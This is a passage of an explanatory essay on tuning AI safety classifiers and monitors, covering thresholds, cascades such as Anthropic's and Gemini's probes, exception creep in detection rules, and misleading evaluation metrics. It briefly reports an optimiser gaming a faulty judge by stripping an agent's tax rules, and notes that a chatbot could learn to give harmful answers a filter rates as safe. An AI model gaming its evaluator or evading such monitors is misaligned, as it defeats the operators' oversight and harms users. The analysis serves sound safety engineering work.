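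Anthropic released the next version, Fable 5.1, on September 1 with the same biology safeguards. For cybersecurity, the Fable 5.1 *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company chose a wider safety margin because the model was more capable. Anthropic still expected fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had produced at launch. So an operator under pressure from users can decide to be more cautious when the potential harm grows.

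The new version also allows all users to search source code for vulnerabilities. Axios reports that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, and lists the changed safeguards among Anthropic's efforts to retain customers. Part of the drop in interventions may come from the new permission and part from a better classifier, so the percentage alone does not show how much the classifier improved.

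### Exceptions that stay in place

Computer security has a longer record of what happens when operators keep making exceptions for harmless activity. Companies monitor their computers with detection rules that raise an alert when a logged event matches a suspicious pattern. One security centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% came from real attacks and 49% came from activity with a legitimate business reason. When a rule raises too many false alarms, an analyst often adds an exception, such as one for a backup program that behaves like malicious software.

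Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, tracked such exceptions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exceptions in 1,642 revisions and removed them in 304, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exceptions ever changed, 481 ended up covering less than they did at the start and 37 ended up covering more. The average number of exceptions per rule also grew, so the collection's growth does not fully explain the increase.

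An estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force after three years. About half of the removals happened within six months, and almost none happened after two years.

Maintainers often seem to have added exceptions because of false alarms. Terms such as "false positive" or "noisy" appeared in 30.9% of their notes on added exceptions, compared with 3.0% of their notes on changes that neither added nor withdrew exceptions.

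Each exception can make a rule more accurate on current activity but also give attackers a way to evade it. Among exceptions based on a file's name or location, 64.1% would also cover an attacker's program if the attacker chose the right filename. Another 33.0% are much harder to exploit because the attacker would need special access to a protected folder.

Maintainers did not seem to review the riskiest exceptions sooner. Where no other rule covered the same attack technique, 63 of 71 exceptions (89%) were still in place, compared with 86% where other rules did. The first group is too small to rule out a modest difference.

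One rule flags programs that load a component used to manage backup copies, as ransomware does just before it encrypts files. In October 2022, the rule's maintainer added an exception for everything in the "Program Files" folder, with a note asking users to replace it with exceptions for the specific applications they run. The broad exception was still there three and a half years later, and everyone who downloads the rule gets it by default.

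Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exceptions last because they silence the alerts that would prompt someone to reconsider them. This explanation fits the data, but they did not test it directly.

The figures are also somewhat uncertain because a program identified the added exceptions. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand, and 83% of the exceptions that could be judged were real. SigmaHQ is a shared collection, so its history may differ from that of rules inside a company. The study does not show that attackers used any of these openings, and many of the exceptions may be sensible.

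Developers can remove old exceptions from a moderation filter more easily, because they can rewrite its rules and retrain it. But exceptions written in plain language could accumulate in a similar way. A user can claim to be a nurse or a student about as easily as an attacker can rename a file. Two of the study's remedies would suit both settings: giving each exception a review date, and checking how easily an attacker could qualify for it before adding it.

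### The weights behind the Gemini probes

Operators can make thresholds less dependent on complaints by deciding beforehand how much each type of error counts. Google DeepMind did this for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the method, which informed the probes that now protect the public versions of Gemini, Google's chatbot model. They chose the threshold that minimised

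weighted error = (50 × false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts + 5 × miss rate on attacks) ÷ 55

A third weight, 2, applies to false alarms on harmless security questions, such as a request to explain a past data breach. It affects the final test scores but not the threshold, because the data used to choose the threshold contained no such questions.

The weights seem to treat false alarms as ten times as important as misses. But they apply to rates, and a rate covers far more cases when it refers to ordinary prompts than when it refers to attacks. Comparing the weights with the formula for expected harm gives the cost ratio they imply:

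cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm = (5 ÷ 50) × (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate

| Base rate of attacks | False alarms as bad as one miss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

For example, 10 million prompts contain 100 attacks if the base rate is 1 in 100,000. Raising the miss rate by one percentage point adds one miss, and raising the false-alarm rate by 0.1 percentage points adds about 10,000 false alarms. Both changes add the same amount to the weighted error, so the weights heavily penalize misses at this base rate.

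Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 after seeing extremely high miss rates. The table shows results for the probe they selected for further experiments.

| | Weight of 1 on misses | Weight of 5 on misses |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary prompts | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| Misses on short attack prompts | 16.71% | 8.58% |
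| Misses on attacks spread over several messages | 39.38% | 26.25% |

The higher weight roughly halved the misses on short attacks and more than tripled the false alarms on ordinary prompts. With 1 attack per 100,000 prompts, this adds about 6,000 false alarms for each additional short attack caught. That is worthwhile if missing an attack is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, as the new weight implies, but not if it is only as bad as 2,000, as the old weight implied. The threshold may not account for all of the change, because the weights also determined which of 100 trained copies of the probe the researchers kept.

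The probe's published weighted error was 0.88% with the old weights and 2.64% with the new ones, although the old version missed about twice as many short attacks. Each score uses its own weights, so a lower score does not mean a better filter.

Another drawback of fixed weights is that a miss counts for less, relative to a false alarm, as attacks become more common. If attacks became 100 times as common, at 1 in 1,000, a miss would count as only 100 times as bad as a false alarm, down from 10,000. To keep the original ratio, the operator would have to raise the weight on misses from 5 to about 500.

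### Making false alarms cheaper

Besides moving the threshold, an operator can reduce the harm that each false alarm does, for example by sending flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. Suppose a miss is as bad as 1,000 refusals of innocent users, so the system should refuse any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. If the weaker model's answer harms an innocent user only a tenth as much as a refusal does, a miss is as bad as 10,000 such answers. The operator can then lower the threshold to about 0.01% and catch more dangerous requests.

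A more capable fallback model gives innocent users better answers, but it may also give more help to the dangerous users whom the classifier correctly flags. By August, Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as Fable 5's fallback for biology. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in this field than Fable 5 and lets it answer biology questions without a fallback of its own.

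A fallback also has to work wherever people use the system. The informal test of Fable 5 ran through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where a block produced an error message instead of an answer from Opus 4.8. One such error could stop an entire automated job, so a false alarm that barely affects a chat user might make a programmer lose several hours of work.

A two-stage cascade keeps most false alarms from reaching the user. A classifier that uses little compute checks every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which decides whether to block them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to passing a case to a manager. The first classifier's threshold can be very low because a flag leads only to a second check.

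The error rates combine as follows, where the second-stage rates apply only to the cases it receives:

miss rate of the cascade = first-stage miss rate + (1 − first-stage miss rate) × second-stage miss rate

false-alarm rate of the cascade = first-stage false-alarm rate × second-stage false-alarm rate

If the first stage misses 1% of dangerous cases and flags 5.5% of safe ones, and the second misses 5% of the dangerous cases it receives and flags 1% of the safe ones, the cascade misses about 6% of dangerous cases and has a false-alarm rate of 0.055%. If a less cautious first stage missed 10%, the cascade would miss 14.5%. The second stage cannot correct these extra misses because it receives only the cases the first stage flags.

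In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the two thresholds of an early cascade by different criteria. They limited misses by setting the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attempts to obtain dangerous answers. This sent about 10% of real traffic to the second stage. They limited false alarms by setting the second threshold so that, on its own, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

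The final version uses a probe as its first stage and a classifier based on a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as its second. For conversations that reach the second stage, the system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Checking an answer while the chatbot is still writing it creates another source of false alarms. An answer may contain hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words), and one mistaken flag is enough to stop it. If each token had an independent 0.001% chance of triggering a false alarm, a harmless answer of 1,000 tokens would have about a 1% chance of being stopped. Cunningham and colleagues train the probe on its average score over 16 consecutive tokens and use a similar running average in operation, so that a single high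 score is less likely to block a harmless answer.

In a month-long test, the final version ran on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but could not block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. Only about 1 in 110 conversations flagged by the probe would therefore have been refused.

Anthropic compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% it reported for its first system in 2025, a drop of 87%. The drop is about a third when measured against the paper's own version of the earlier design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. An intermediate cascade without the probe refused only 0.036%, but needed about eight times as much computing. Testers found fewer serious ways around the final system than around the earlier ones, so the lower refusal rate does not seem to have come from accepting more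 misses.

Kramár and colleagues use a cascade with two thresholds on the probe's score. The system passes prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost of running Gemini 2.5 Flash on every prompt. The margins of error overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Because the probe can block a prompt without a second check, its upper threshold has to be high enough to avoid false alarms.

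Cascades remove much of the pressure from user complaints, because users do not notice when the first stage flags them by mistake. But every flag uses computing power, so the operator has a financial reason to raise the first stage's threshold. A higher threshold would miss more dangerous requests, but the operator would not notice this from the computing bill or from complaints, because the bill would fall and refusals would probably fall slightly too. To find the extra misses, the operator has to run the second classifier on a random sample of conversations that the first stage passed, or test the whole cascade on known dangerous requests.

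## People and other models that depend on the classifier

A classifier update can make the system less safe even when it reduces both misses and false alarms without anyone resetting the threshold. Such an update looks better however the two errors are weighted, but people and other models act on the classifier's output and may respond differently to the new version.

Suppose a filter misses 10% of dangerous requests. A human reviewer checks the requests it passes and catches 60% of those misses, so 4% of dangerous requests get through. A new version misses only 5% and raises fewer false alarms. But the reviewer trusts it more, checks less carefully and catches only 10% of its misses, so 4.5% get through. In general,

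system miss rate = classifier's miss rate × share of its misses that nothing else catches

The update halved the classifier's miss rate, but the share of misses that slipped past the reviewer more than doubled, from 40% to 90%.

### Models that use another model's output

The same thing can happen when a second model takes the reviewer's place. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gave the first systematic account of this problem. It defines a self-defeating improvement as one where a model does better on its own test but a second model that uses its output does worse, even after engineers retrain the second model on the new output. The definition includes retraining because a model often performs poorly at first on unfamiliar inputs.

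Wu and colleagues divide the second (downstream) model's avoidable error into three parts. At least one of them must grow for an improvement to be self-defeating:

- Upstream error grows when the first model's output no longer contains the information that the second one needs. An image model might get better at telling cats from dogs by making all dogs look alike, which would ruin it for a model that identifies breeds.
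- Approximation error grows when the information is there but the second model is too simple to use it. For example, a model that can only draw straight boundaries may do worse if more accurate inputs need a curved one.
- Estimation error grows when the second model could use the new output but has too few training examples to learn how.

When two models provide inputs to a third, improving one can make the other less useful. In an invented example, a system blocks a request if either of two filters flags it.

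| | Filter A, old | Filter A, new | Filter B | System with old A | System with new A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses per 100 dangerous requests | 20 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| False alarms per 100 safe requests | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The new filter A is better on both counts, but it misses the same 10 requests as filter B, eight of which the old filter A caught. Retraining the rule that combines the two labels could remove the false alarms but could not recover those eight, because they now get the same two labels as the 96 safe requests that neither filter flags.

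Wu and colleagues tested a system of the kind a self-driving car might use. One model estimates depth by comparing images from two cameras, and others use its estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. Training the depth model with a different loss cut its average error from 1.28 to 1.21. The researchers then retrained two types of detector on the new estimates. The table shows the detectors' average precision, which summarises precision across levels of recall (higher is better).

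| Detector | Old depth model | New depth model | Perfect depth data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Three of the four scores fell, and all four fell on a second measure, which scores positions as seen from above. The drops for cars are about one point, and the paper gives no margins of error, so chance may explain them. Average precision combines misses and false alarms, so these figures do not show how many more pedestrians a car would fail to see.

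The depth model's error fell for objects within 20 metres but rose for more distant ones. Most cars in the data are far away, which probably explains the result for cars. An operator could have found the increase in error by checking the depth errors at each distance.

The pedestrian result is more surprising, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the depth estimates had improved. But the detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines were now noisier. When Wu and colleagues trained the detectors on nearby pedestrians alone, the new depth model raised Point-RCNN's score from 30.53 to 34.20 and Frustum PointNet's from 44.10 to 46.14. This only returned Point-RCNN to about its original score, before the depth model changed.

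In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues found a simpler form of the problem in a system that writes captions for photographs. They paid people to correct the output of one component at a time, leaving the others unchanged. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the first component wrongly listed a computer. Removing that word made the caption worse, because the next component rated a bear in glasses as unlikely and described a person instead.

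Across 1,000 images, correcting the list of activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%, a drop too small to mean much. Correcting the objects raised it to 69.1%, and correcting all three components raised it to 86.9%. Most improvements to a component therefore helped, and the harm was mainly in individual cases.

Later work has tried to prevent such conflicts. *Optimas* (2025) improves each component of a system against its own score, while keeping that score aligned with the performance of the whole system. This requires fewer runs of the full system than testing every change that way.

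### Updates that break users' expectations

People learn from experience when to trust a classifier, and an update can make that experience misleading. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the imagined example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to hospital. The software is right 95% of the time, and the doctor has learned to rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes errors on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps trusting it because they don't know about those errors.

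Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which online workers decided whether objects were defective. For each object, a worker could accept an AI's recommendation or ask for the correct answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and asking for the answer earned nothing. The AI's errors followed a pattern that workers could learn, such as always being wrong about blue squares.

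Halfway through the 150 rounds, some workers got an update that raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85% without introducing new errors. For example, the AI might now be wrong only about small blue squares. These workers scored higher than they would have without an update. Others got an equally accurate update that made errors on objects the AI had previously judged correctly, and they scored lower than workers whose AI stayed at 80%.

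The payments help explain this result. A worker who always knew when to trust the AI would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 objects, the better AI could add only 15 cents, less than a worker would lose by accepting one wrong recommendation. In a longer game, workers would have had more time to learn the new pattern and recover their losses. But in medicine or security, the penalty for a mistake can be far more than four times the reward for a correct decision.

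Bansal and colleagues measure how disruptive an update is with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They trained classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The larger training set improved the area under the ROC curve in all six comparisons, but compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%.

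The lowest score was for a model of hospital deaths, where the new version got wrong 60% of the cases the old version had got right. If the old version was right more than about 63% of the time, the new one must have been less accurate overall, even though it ranked patients better. Part of the incompatibility may therefore come from a change in operating point.

Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty for new errors to the training loss:

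new loss = ordinary loss + λ × ordinary loss on cases the old version got right

A higher λ makes the update more compatible but eventually less accurate. In the tests, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user's experience and reports a better trade-off on average, although the gains varied widely between users. For a safety classifier, a developer could apply the extra penalty only to dangerous cases that the old version caught, since reviewers may have stopped checking those.

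### Paying less attention to a better AI

An update can also make people less attentive. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this by hiring 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They decided which applicants had strong enough mathematical skills for an interview, and Dell'Acqua checked their decisions against the applicants' real test results.

Dell'Acqua randomly gave the recruiters no AI or one of three AI tools, and told those with a tool how accurate it was. The recruiters received feedback on the first 12 applications, and the main results come from the other 32. The table gives averages calculated from the study's estimates, which exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

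| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | AI right over 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter's decision correct | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Recruiter followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The two groups' rates of correct decisions differed by only one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The study's claim that the better AI led to worse judgements relies on a 10-point score that also includes the recruiters' confidence. The gap on that score was 0.2 points and only borderline significant (p = 0.05 to 0.06).

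Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85%-accurate AI working alone would have beaten every group except the one with near-perfect advice. Its users lowered accuracy by about 11 points by overruling it, so they arguably relied on it too little for this task. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but thinks the difference in time is more likely to. No direct replication seems to have appeared by late 2026.

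Other experiments show that people often accept wrong advice from AI. But these experiments compare using AI with not using it, so they don't show whether a better AI makes people less careful. In one study, researchers chose questions that AI models usually get wrong. AI advice cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*.

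*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a milder effect on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong, although people adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues studied people checking research papers for mistakes, a task closer to safety review. AI assistance had no measurable benefit, and people who had it found fewer major errors.

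Dell'Acqua's mathematical model shows how a better AI could cause more errors even if its users know exactly how good it is. Suppose a careful check is always right, but a reviewer considers it worth the effort only if a case has at least a 10% chance of being dangerous. With a useless classifier, every case has a 20% chance, so the reviewer checks them all and misses nothing. A better classifier divides the cases into two equal groups, with chances of 8% and 32%. Out of every 100 cases, the reviewer now skips the 50 in the safer group and misses the 4 that are dangerous.

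This is a sensible choice for the reviewer, who considers a miss 10 times as bad as having to do a check, so skipping 50 checks makes up for 5 misses. But an operator who considers a miss 100 times as bad as a check would be much worse off.

Qi and Wang (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, workers divide limited time between projects, and a better AI always raises total output if they judge its ability correctly. Output can fall only if they overrate it. The main difference between the two models is that Qi and Wang's workers want to maximise that same total output, whereas Dell'Acqua's weigh accuracy against their own effort. Giving reviewers accurate information about a classifier may therefore not be enough if they bear little of the harm from a miss.

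Paying reviewers for accuracy becomes harder as the classifier improves. If 1% of passed cases are dangerous, a reviewer who earns a bonus for each one found can expect one bonus per 100 checks. If the share falls to 0.01%, the bonus has to be 100 times as large to keep the expected bonus per check the same. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains this problem, which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox.

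Feedback may help people who rely on a classifier. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses earlier experiments and finds that in the few that gave people feedback, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone. Reviewers of a safety classifier often get little feedback, because many of its misses are never discovered.

### Relaxing other safeguards

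Designers and managers can also respond to a better classifier by removing other protections or allowing riskier uses. If an update halves the miss rate but the operator opens the system to three times as many dangerous cases, the harm from misses rises by 50%. Harm can also rise if the operator removes a safeguard that limited the damage from each miss.

*Safety*, a textbook chapter on engineering with machine learning, borrows an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion more violent. A valve that releases gas when the pressure gets too high can make even a thin-walled tank safe. For a chatbot, a better classifier is like a thicker wall, and limits on what the model can do after the classifier misses something are like a valve.

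The tank example shows how a more reliable part can make failures worse, but not how often designers drop other safeguards. On that question, the chapter offers only the observation that many projects treat model robustness as their safety strategy, often in place of a broader one. No study seems to have measured whether operators relax other safeguards after a classifier improves.

The available cases are only loosely related. Qi and Wang describe how the payments company Klarna publicised a chatbot that it said could do the work of hundreds of customer-service agents, then brought human workers back. In AI safety, Anthropic's classifiers allow it to offer Fable 5 to the public, while access to Mythos 5 remains restricted. The benefits of wider access may well justify such a decision. But a better classifier can then lead to more exposure to danger, so its miss rate alone does not show whether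 total harm has fallen.

### Training the generator to avoid borderline answers

An operator can also make a system safer by changing the model that the classifier checks instead of the classifier itself. Developers often train a chatbot to give answers that its classifier is less likely to block. But Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that this training can push answers to just below the classifier's threshold, where the classifier makes the most mistakes.

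Their argument starts from the expected value of an answer. Let t be the probability that the answer is unsafe, u its value to the user, and λ the harm from blocking a safe answer. Showing an unsafe answer does a harm of 1. Then

value if the filter shows the answer = u − t

value if the filter blocks the answer = −λ × (1 − t)

The table applies this to a filter with a threshold of 50%, with u at 0.5 and λ at 1.

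| Probability that the answer is unsafe | Filter's decision | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Show | 0.45 |
| 45% | Show | 0.05 |
| 55% | Block | −0.45 |
| 95% | Block | −0.05 |

A clearly safe answer is best, but a clearly unsafe one does little harm because the filter will stop it. On each side of the threshold, the answers closest to it are the worst. Ball and Haupt therefore reward the chatbot for answers that are useful and that the filter can judge with confidence, whichever way it decides.

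Four small open models were trained on 7,880 prompts, including ordinary requests, harmful questions and jailbreaks, with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. GPT-4.1 then rated the models' answers to 1,000 new prompts for helpfulness (1 to 4) and harm (0 to 3).

| Model | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after | Harm before | Harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 2.13 | 2.26 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
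| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 2.63 | 2.66 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 2.77 | 2.71 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Harm fell for every model. Helpfulness dropped for only one, and that drop was not statistically significant. When Ball and Haupt left usefulness out of the reward, the three larger models did about as well, but the smallest started refusing almost everything.

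Another variant made matters worse by rewarding the models for giving more blatantly unsafe answers to unsafe prompts, so that the filter would catch them more easily. The models learned not to refuse, and the filter missed some of their unsafe answers. The largest model's harm score rose from 0.14 to 0.27. The filter also blocked 305 of its answers, up from 33, which made the model less helpful.

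Ball and Haupt compared their models with the originals, not with models trained in the usual way to avoid being blocked. Some of the improvement may therefore come from extra safety training in general rather than from avoiding the threshold. The reward also treats a miss and a blocked safe answer as equally harmful, though they note that operators could choose their own weighting.

The method also depends on the filter being more accurate when it is confident. Just as an agent can learn to seek out a shield's errors, a chatbot could learn to give harmful answers that the filter confidently rates as safe. Using GPT-4.1 as a separate judge makes it less likely that such answers explain the results.

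*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes how a faulty evaluator led an automatic optimiser to make an agent worse at its job. Because of a labelling error, the optimiser treated the agent's correct warnings about missing tax clauses as false alarms. It then removed the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the agent's score.

### When a better classifier guarantees a safer system

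A new classifier is certain to leave a system at least as safe as before if it meets three conditions:

1. It gets every case right that the old one got right.
2. Everyone and everything that uses its labels responds to each label as before, and the system handles the same cases.
3. A correct label never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong label would in the same case.

Each case then either keeps its old label and outcome, or has a wrong label corrected without making the outcome worse. Bansal and colleagues call an update that meets the first condition "globally compatible", and acknowledge that this is hard to achieve in practice. The teddy bear caption broke the third condition, because the next component had worked better with the wrong word.

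Fewer total misses and fewer total false alarms can replace the first condition if all misses are equally harmful and all false alarms are equally harmful. With the two filters, misses were not equally harmful, because a miss by filter A did harm only when filter B missed the same request.

People often break the second condition by changing how carefully they check. An operator can guard against this by checking that the new classifier alone misses no more dangerous cases than the old classifier and its reviewers missed together. The miss rate then would not rise even if reviewers stopped looking for misses, as long as they didn't overrule correct flags. The new filter in the example at the start of this section failed this test, because it missed 5% of dangerous cases and the limit was 4%. The recruiters with an 85% accurate AI made decisions that were only 74% accurate, which suggests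 that reviewers can't be relied on to leave correct flags in place.

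## Which evaluation measures reveal a loss of safety

An operator needs the miss rates of both classifiers to check that the new one misses no more dangerous cases than the old one. Developers often publish a single score instead. Combining misses and false alarms into one score always involves weighting one against the other, and the people who use the score may not know the weights.

The table shows scores for the two classifiers from the earlier example of 100,000 cases, 1,000 of them dangerous. The old classifier misses 20 dangerous cases and raises 9,900 false alarms, while the new one misses 200 and raises 1,980. Higher scores are better on every measure. The last column gives the implied cost ratio, which is the number of extra false alarms that would lower the score as much as one extra miss. For the F-scores, this ratio differs between the two classifiers.

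| Measure | Old classifier | New classifier | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.901 | 0.978 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.940 | 0.890 | 99 |
| F1 | 0.165 | 0.423 | 11 (old), 4 (new) |
| F2 | 0.329 | 0.590 | 14 (old), 7 (new) |
| F10 | 0.893 | 0.786 | 112 (old), 127 (new) |

The old classifier does less harm if a miss is more than 44 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who believes misses are that bad but chooses by accuracy, F1 or F2 would pick the new classifier, which misses ten times as many dangerous cases.

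Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and the share of safe cases that the classifier passes. Dangerous cases count for half of the score, however few there are. With 1,000 dangerous cases and 99,000 safe ones, a miss lowers the score as much as 99 false alarms do. Balanced accuracy is thus cautious when danger is rare, but only by coincidence, because the base rate sets the weight of a miss. A miss counts as much as 999 false alarms at a base rate of 0.1% and as much as 9 at a base rate of 10%, although it may do the same harm in both settings.

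*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) assesses 32 measures, partly by checking whether a model gets its best expected score by giving the correct probabilities. Accuracy passes this test only if the threshold is 50%, and balanced accuracy only if the threshold equals the base rate. Neither is usually the right threshold for a medical decision.

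### F-scores and the choice of beta

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F-beta is a more general version that can give more weight to recall:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × dangers caught ÷ ((1 + β²) × dangers caught + β² × misses + false alarms)

F2 might seem to make a miss twice as bad as a false alarm, but the formula multiplies misses by β², which is 4. The implied cost ratio is usually higher still, because each miss also reduces the number of dangers caught. Comparing the effect of one extra miss with that of one extra false alarm gives

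implied cost ratio = (1 + β²) ÷ F-beta − 1

The F-score treats one miss as equal to β² false alarms when the classifier is perfect, and to more as the score falls. F1 therefore treats a miss as equal to about 4 false alarms for the new classifier and 11 for the old one. An operator who tunes a threshold to maximise F1 unknowingly chooses this ratio too. If the highest F1 the classifier can reach is 0.42, the threshold that maximises F1 is half of that, a 21% risk, which is far too high for most serious dangers.

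If an operator considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the square root of that ratio is a reasonable first guess for β, so they might use F10. But this guess can favor the more harmful classifier. In the example, F-beta is higher for the old classifier whenever β is above about 5.8. An operator who considers a miss 36 times as bad as a false alarm and uses F6 would keep the old classifier, although its total harm is 10,620 and the new one's is 9,180. Anyone who knows the ratio well enough to choose β can avoid this error by calculating expected harm directly.

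### Areas under curves

The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, is the average sensitivity across all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%. It doesn't depend on a threshold, so it implies no particular weighting of misses against false alarms and can't reveal a badly chosen threshold. The invented request filter, for example, had the same AUROC before and after its operator raised the threshold.

AUROC also counts performance at false-alarm rates that no operator would accept. Suppose a filter scores every attack higher than 92 of 100 safe prompts and lower than the other eight. Its AUROC is 0.92, but if the operator can tolerate false alarms on only five of the safe prompts, the filter catches no attacks.

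Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found cases very close to this. They tested four detectors that read a language model's internal signals, using four chat models and 12 families of jailbreaks. With one chat model, a detector had an AUROC of 0.918 on one family but caught only 0.2% of those jailbreaks at a threshold meant to produce 5% false alarms. With another chat model, the detector caught 11.4% of the same family at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and 100% at a rate of 7.6%. When false alarms were limited to 1%, no detector had an average recall above 41.6% with any chat model, although average AUROCs reached 0.962.

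The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises precision across all levels of recall. Some researchers recommend it when danger is rare, because correctly passing the many safe cases does not raise the score. But a classifier that ranks cases at random has an AUPRC equal to the base rate, so scores from test sets with different base rates are not comparable. Van Calster and colleagues find AUPRC hard to interpret. They defend AUROC as a measure of ranking alone, and think it is a mistake to expect AUROC to show whether a model is useful.

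AUPRC can hide a poor threshold too. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports AUPRC, and F1 at a threshold of 50%, for 13 moderation filters. The smallest version of Google's ShieldGemma had an average AUPRC of 77% but an average F1 of 35%. In a separate test of harmless requests that look dangerous, it wrongly flagged only 2.5% of prompts, so the low F1 probably comes mainly from harmful content it missed. A lower threshold might correct this, but someone who saw only the AUPRC would not know to try one.

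### Fixing one error rate

Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate measures how much misuse a classifier catches when false alarms are kept to a level the operator can handle. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, chose it for monitors that watch AI agents. They rejected F1 because it depends on how common misuse is, and misuse is much rarer in the real world than in a test set. They required a false-alarm rate below 10% because they assumed that an operator has a fixed budget for checking false alarms.

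The false positive limit at which recall is measured has to match the system. A filter that checks 10 million safe requests a day would produce a million false alarms at a 10% false positive rate and 100,000 at 1%. The cascade that Anthropic tested on real conversations would have refused only 0.05% of traffic, so recall at a 1% false positive rate would be a poor guide to its performance.

The reverse measure, the false-alarm rate at a fixed miss rate, suits an operator with a limit on misses, such as a trauma centre. The two measures can rank classifiers differently. In the earlier example of crossing ROC curves, the new classifier was better at a false-alarm limit of 4%, with at most 20% of dangers missed, but at a fixed miss rate of 2% it raised three times as many false alarms as the old one.

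Neither measure implies a single cost ratio. The ratio depends on the base rate and on how many extra false alarms it takes to catch one more dangerous case at the chosen point on the curve. Van Calster and colleagues therefore object to targets such as "at least 90% sensitivity", which may require very different thresholds in different populations. Their objection is strong where the operator can decide how to weigh misses against false alarms, but it matters less where a regulator has set the limit. Even then, the operator should work out how many false alarms the limit requires for each miss it prevents.

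### Expected cost and net benefit

Expected cost is the same quantity as expected harm, so it uses whatever cost ratio the operator chooses. Net benefit presents the same trade-off as a gain:

net benefit = (dangers caught − false alarms ÷ cost ratio) ÷ number of cases

A classifier that flags nothing has a net benefit of zero, and a perfect one has a net benefit equal to the base rate. At a cost ratio of 100, the old classifier in the example has a net benefit of 0.0088 and the new one 0.0078. At a ratio of 10, the old classifier's net benefit is slightly negative, so using it is worse than having no classifier.

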